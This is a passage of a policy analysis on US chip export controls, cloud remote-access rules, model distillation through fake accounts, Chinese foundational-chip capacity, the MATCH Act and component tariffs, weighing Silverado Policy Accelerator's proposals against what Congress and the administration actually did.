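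Supporters see the loose wording as a strength because it lets industry choose methods that work. But the Commerce Department could also accept audits and paperwork and never require a delay check, which means much of the bill's value depends on how the department applies it. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it was still pending the final defence bill on 4 December 2026.

### Rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Alperovitch pointed to plans by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to assemble Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a company in Singapore. He called for "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, that would make cloud companies check who rents from them.

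He himself says that renting chips is less useful to the Chinese military than owning them, because classified data cannot go on a foreign public cloud. But a company can train a model just as well on rented chips as on its own, so renting matters a great deal if the contest is over who builds the best AI.

In November 2026, BIS went further than he had asked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

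"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, a little over a third of the capacity of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. Small customers can keep renting without a licence, but a supplier would almost certainly need one to serve a company training a leading model. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so splitting the work between them would not avoid the limit.

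The rule makes customer checks more important but does not fully impose the system Alperovitch wants. It depends on what the supplier knows, whereas an identity rule would require every cloud company to find out who its customers are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to fill part of that gap by asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips.

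### Copied and stolen models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies commonly and legitimately do this with their own models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

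Alperovitch calls this theft. He wants Congress to direct the FBI to work with AI and cloud companies to find and shut down the networks of fake accounts, and to prosecute the people who pay for them. Shutting down accounts is more realistic than prosecution, since the people responsible are mostly in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The law is also unsettled. Using fake accounts may be fraud, but it is less clear that a model's answers are property that someone can steal.

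Distillation also makes chip controls less effective. If a company can copy some of a rival's progress by asking the rival's model questions, it needs less computing power to stay close behind. Tighter chip controls would give it more reason to copy.

A spy could copy a model without distillation by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Alperovitch proposes no measures to protect weights in his testimony, and Silverado Policy Accelerator's page on its semiconductor work lists nothing on protecting them or on defending data centres against intruders. The closest item is *Scaling Servers*, a June 2025 report on US production, imports and exports of servers, which is part of a project on the supply of data centre equipment rather than its security. The gap is surprising because Alperovitch, Silverado's co-founder, made his name identifying state-backed hackers.

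### What Silverado asked for and what happened

The Silverado recommendation that most closely matched later policy came from its Russia report. David and colleagues recommended a joint task force on export enforcement that would add the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to existing work by the Commerce and Justice departments. On 16 February 2023, less than four weeks after the report came out, the government launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the same four participants. Officials were probably planning it before the report, since an operation across several agencies is hard to set up that quickly.

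The timing suggests that Silverado did not influence the location-verification legislation. The House bill had required location checks since May 2025, and the draft that named ping checks is dated the day before Alperovitch posted his proposal. He may have advised the bill's sponsors privately, but the public record shows only that he supported an idea already before Congress.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the cloud rule. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked the rule to increased scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. The Commerce Department had proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, before Alperovitch asked for them.

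## Chipmaking machines and older chips

Silverado's most distinctive claim is about the cheap chips that Washington has mostly left unrestricted. China can still buy most of the equipment to make them, which is why Alperovitch fears a "Strait of Hormuz" cutoff of these chips in retaliation for the controls on advanced ones. Stewart (2025) likened American policy to stopping China from making carbon fibre while letting it corner the market in aluminium. She made the comparison in *Dominance by Design*, her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

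In her account, Chinese companies use state money to build more factories than the market would support, then sell at prices that drive out foreign rivals. Buyers come to depend on the Chinese companies, and Beijing can then withhold supplies.

Beijing has already used supplies in this way. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move US intelligence agencies described as a response to American chip controls. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. Within weeks Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico.

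But Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain. The Chinese factory packages them into finished chips, so building more wafer factories outside China would not have prevented the stoppage. Silverado's remedies deal mostly with where companies make wafers.

### Subsidies, owners and prices

Silverado made the economic case in October 2023 with *Foundational Fabs*. Andrew David, Stewart and three colleagues used published prices and industry data to trace China's role from chip design to packaging. They found that foundational chips made up about three-quarters of capacity at foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. The number of Chinese chip design firms grew from 736 in 2015 to 3,243 in 2022.

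Stewart's testimony updated the figures on state support. China's national chip fund had invested more than $50 billion in its first two phases and planned another $47 billion, and provincial funds had put in about $45 billion. The total is much more than the roughly $50 billion in the American CHIPS Act, but the Chinese money is not equivalent to grants because it buys shares that may pay a return.

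She also used WireScreen, a database of company ownership, to trace who controls the main manufacturers. State bodies are among the largest owners of SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two biggest foundries, and governments own more than 80 percent of the memory maker CXMT and more than 90 percent of its competitor YMTC. State owners can tolerate low profits for longer than private ones, but state ownership doesn't show that any of these companies sells below cost.

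The evidence on prices is patchier. *Foundational Fabs* found that Chinese companies charged 20 to more than 30 percent less than foreign competitors for some chips in 2022 and 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security began a survey in January 2024, and the resulting *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found a smaller gap. Where American chip suppliers could compare prices, 72 percent of wafers were cheaper at Chinese-owned foundries, and the median price there was 10 percent lower.

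These figures can both be right. Silverado looked at finished chips, whose Chinese sellers may also save on design and packaging or accept thinner margins, while BIS looked only at what foundries charge. Because Silverado's range describes selected products, BIS's median is a better guide to the usual discount, at least for foundry work.

The steepest price cuts have been in silicon carbide, a material used in power chips for electric cars. Stewart quotes an industry source who said Chinese suppliers were charging as little as $500 for a wafer that the American company Wolfspeed had sold for $1,500 two years earlier. Wolfspeed's share of that market fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024, and the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, though heavy debts and weak demand also contributed.

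### How much the United States depends on Chinese chips

In 2024, China supplied 34 percent of US chip imports by number but only 5 percent by value. Stewart counts more than 15 billion Chinese chips worth $2.1 billion, or about 14 cents each. Other imported chips averaged roughly $1.40. Only 1.6 billion of the Chinese chips were integrated circuits, and most of the rest were simple parts such as diodes and transistors.

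Silverado's next trade report, *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025), found the same pattern worldwide. China exported almost three times as many chips as Taiwan in 2024, but Taiwan earned more from its exports.

Neither the number of chips nor their value measures dependence well. The number gives a diode the same weight as a processor, and the value understates the importance of a cheap part that a car can't run without. Both also omit the Chinese chips that arrive inside finished products.

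BIS tried to count chips from Chinese-owned foundries by asking 97 companies what was in their products. They made up 2.8 percent of all the chips by number and 1.3 percent by value, but about two-thirds of the products, measured by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one. The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips. At 2.8 percent, about 48 of them would be from Chinese-owned foundries.

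A sudden cutoff of Chinese chips could disrupt many products, even though China is far from dominating the supply. How long the disruption lasted would depend on whether companies had other sources. American suppliers told BIS that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips they had made at Chinese-owned foundries. Chips from those foundries made up less than 2 percent of the suppliers' sales, so the chips with no alternative were probably well under 1 percent. Manufacturers could also stockpile such cheap parts much more easily than a country could stockpile imported oil.

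### The dispute over overcapacity

Stewart told the commission that China would have 30 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of 2025, nearly double Taiwan's share, and 32 percent by 2027. Analysts disagree about whether there will be enough demand for this capacity.

CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* compares several studies from spring 2024. The French institute IFRI called fears of a flood of Chinese chips unfounded but warned that prices could fall if Chinese suppliers pushed Western ones out of China. The Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies dominated investment in 20 to 40 nanometre chips, but quoted an estimate that China made only 12 percent of the chips it needed in 2023. Bernstein, an investment research firm, thought China would need about four more years of spending at the 2023 rate to meet its own demand for older logic chips. The historian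 Chris Miller was more worried, because a third of the new chipmaking capacity under construction worldwide was in China.

According to CSIS, the supply of older chips is hard to estimate because companies delay or cancel factories they have announced, and some Chinese plants are unproductive or mothballed. Demand is even harder to measure, because China puts many of the chips it buys into goods for export. The head of one European chip company said Chinese factories re-exported about half of the chips it shipped to China. A proper estimate would need forecasts for about 80 kinds of product.

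Stewart says supply of 22 and 28 nanometre chips would exceed demand by 230 percent by 2027, which would mean foundries could make more than three times as many of these chips as buyers wanted. But her chart is titled "Worldwide Increase in Foundry Capacity and Demand", so the figure may instead compare how fast the two are growing. She acknowledges that more extensive data on overcapacity is hard to get.

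The retaliation argument could hold even without a glut. CSIS advises governments to worry less about overcapacity and more about relying on one country for essential chips. In the short run, a worldwide surplus might help American buyers, because foundries outside China would have spare capacity to fill their orders. But those foundries could close before the buyers need them.

### Who sells China its machines

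China can expand chip production quickly because it buys so much foreign chipmaking equipment. In *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), Silverado used Chinese customs data to show that these imports rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025. The share from the United States fell from 23 percent to 9 percent.

American shipments grew by more than 80 percent, from about $2.5 billion (23 percent of $10.7 billion) to about $4.6 billion (9 percent of $51.1 billion), even though their share shrank.

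Shipments have probably fallen since the 2022 controls. An earlier Silverado report, quoted in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, put American equipment exports to China at $6.4 billion in 2022 and $5.9 billion in 2023. Those totals may not match China's import records exactly.

Customs data also records where a machine comes from, which may not be where its maker is based. If Applied Materials, an American company, builds a machine in Singapore and ships it to Shanghai, China records an import from Singapore, its third-largest source. Stewart notes that American companies earned 47 percent of the world's equipment revenue in 2022. Yet factories in the United States produced only $13.8 billion of equipment that year, about 13 percent of the $108 billion world total. Some American equipment falls under other statistical headings, but the 9 percent figure understates how much American companies have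 at stake in China.

Silverado treats China's record imports of chipmaking machines as a sign of growth in foundational chips. This is reasonable because export controls already block much of the advanced equipment, but the import figures don't show what the machines will make. Some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines can make both foundational and advanced chips, and SMIC has used DUV lithography to make advanced chips for Huawei. Chinese companies may also be stockpiling machines before the controls tighten again.

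### Tighter controls on equipment

Silverado wants to restrict machines for foundational chips too. *Foundational Fabs* called for an agreement with Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, and stressed that the controls could not be unilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank Calls for Multilateral Export Controls Over Low-Level Chip Tools*. It also urged governments to help equipment makers find new customers.

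By June 2025 Stewart was more willing to force allies to restrict their sales. She still wanted to persuade them first, for example with lower tariffs, but said that if they refused, the administration could consider using the foreign direct product rule to block Dutch and Japanese sales. Her reason was that controls on American equipment alone would shift business to ASML, the Dutch lithography company, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

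The MATCH Act, which Alperovitch endorsed in April 2026, works in much the same way. As introduced that month, it would ban DUV lithography exports to all of China, name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. After that, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to the allies' companies. The bill would also write existing controls into law, so a president could not trade them away in talks with China.

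The MATCH Act's biggest effect could be on maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American companies are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing. But many of the service engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. ChinaTalk expects China to replace some parts and etching machines with its own, but to struggle much more with lithography.

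Negotiators have since softened this part. Faisal reports that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, whereas the earlier draft would have banned servicing outright.

The MATCH Act fits Silverado's view of allies better than its view of older chips. Its Senate sponsors are targeting equipment that China cannot build itself, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), and ChinaTalk considers older chips irrelevant. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). These machines put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. Factories use them for 28 nanometre chips as well as advanced ones, but chips of 90 nanometres and larger generally don't need them. The act would therefore slow China's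 production of the newest foundational chips but leave much of its other foundational production unaffected.

### What the controls cost

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Dutch leaders have objected mainly on sovereignty grounds. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit on 2 December 2026, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both quotations come from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but EconoTimes also reports the Dutch resistance.

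ChinaTalk cites Ronald Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan gave up within months. This time the United States has negotiated for years first, and the Netherlands and Japan already restrict some equipment. But the two countries have more reason to refuse controls on machines for ordinary chips, because the military case is weaker and the lost sales are larger.

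American companies would lose business as well. *Collateral Damage* summarises a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the October 2022 controls cut the combined market value of affected American companies by $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, though their capital spending held steady. Controls on foundational equipment would take away sales that American toolmakers still have, leaving them less money for research. The MATCH Act would hurt American toolmakers less, because it mainly extends rules they already follow to their foreign competitors.

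### Component tariffs

Silverado's other main remedy is a component tariff, an import duty on the Chinese chips inside a finished product. An ordinary chip tariff doesn't apply to most of these chips. Suppose a $500 dishwasher assembled in Mexico contains $8 worth of chips made in China. The existing 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips doesn't apply, because the import is a Mexican dishwasher. A component tariff at the same rate would add $4 in duty.

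Stewart would apply the duty only to the value of the chips, and count a chip as Chinese if the wafer was made in China. She also proposes a discount for products that contain American chips. If a $100 product contains $10 worth, customs would subtract four times that amount, or $40, and apply the tariff to the remaining $60. At a 10 percent tariff, the importer would save $4.

The tariff itself might not change much. At the average share BIS found, a product with $1,000 worth of chips would contain $13 worth from Chinese-owned foundries, so a 50 percent duty would cost $6.50. Tracing all the chips could cost more than the duty. In the BIS survey, 44 percent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, and chips often have no visible mark of who made them. The discount is a much stronger incentive, since in Stewart's example it equals 40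 percent of the price of the American chips.

To address the tracing problem, her proposed "Know Your Chip" law would gradually require importers to find out who designed and made the chips in their products. Importers would bear the cost and probably pass some of it on to customers. But the law could be more useful than the tariff, because companies would learn which products they would lose if China cut off chip supplies.

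Stewart also worries that a tariff on Chinese chips alone would move orders to other Asian countries that Beijing could threaten. She therefore suggests considering the tariff for any country vulnerable to Chinese disruption. Taiwan would be the obvious case, but including it would greatly raise costs for American buyers and give many more allies a grievance.

### What the government did

Washington has used both of the trade laws that Silverado recommended, but not for component tariffs. In May 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would double the tariff on Chinese chips to 50 percent under Section 301, which targets unfair foreign practices. That December, it opened a second Section 301 case, on foundational chips. Silverado asked for a component tariff in its *Written Testimony on USTR's Initiation of Section 301 Investigation*. A year after the case opened, the Trump administration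 ruled against China's practices but set the new tariff at zero until June 2027.

In November 2026 the administration proposed more Section 301 tariffs, this time over excess manufacturing capacity in China, the EU and other trading partners (IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026)). The proposal leaves out chips because Section 232, the national security law, already covers them (안, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (2026)).

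The Section 232 tariff was almost the opposite of Silverado's proposal. In January 2026 the administration put a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The following month Silverado urged the administration to use the same finding for component tariffs and equipment controls. A review that could have widened the duty was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

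Congress has given Silverado more of what it wanted. As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act and the chip export and tracing bills were pending, awaiting the final defence bill. The House version of the defence bill would also stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese silicon carbide chips (Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)).

At least one official document cites Silverado. The commission's 2025 annual report refers on page 499 to Stewart's testimony, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2025 Report* (2025). Her evidence therefore reached a body that advises Congress but cannot make policy. The government had not adopted component tariffs or Know Your Chip by early December 2026.

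The timing suggests that Silverado had little influence on the policies that did go ahead. The House select committee endorsed tariffs on older Chinese chips two months after *Foundational Fabs* came out, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had already raised the problem that summer (Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*). Silverado also asked the Treasury to make American investors disclose stakes in Chinese makers of foundational chips. The Treasury did so in its 2024 rule, but it had raised the idea in August 2023, two months before Silverado published its report.
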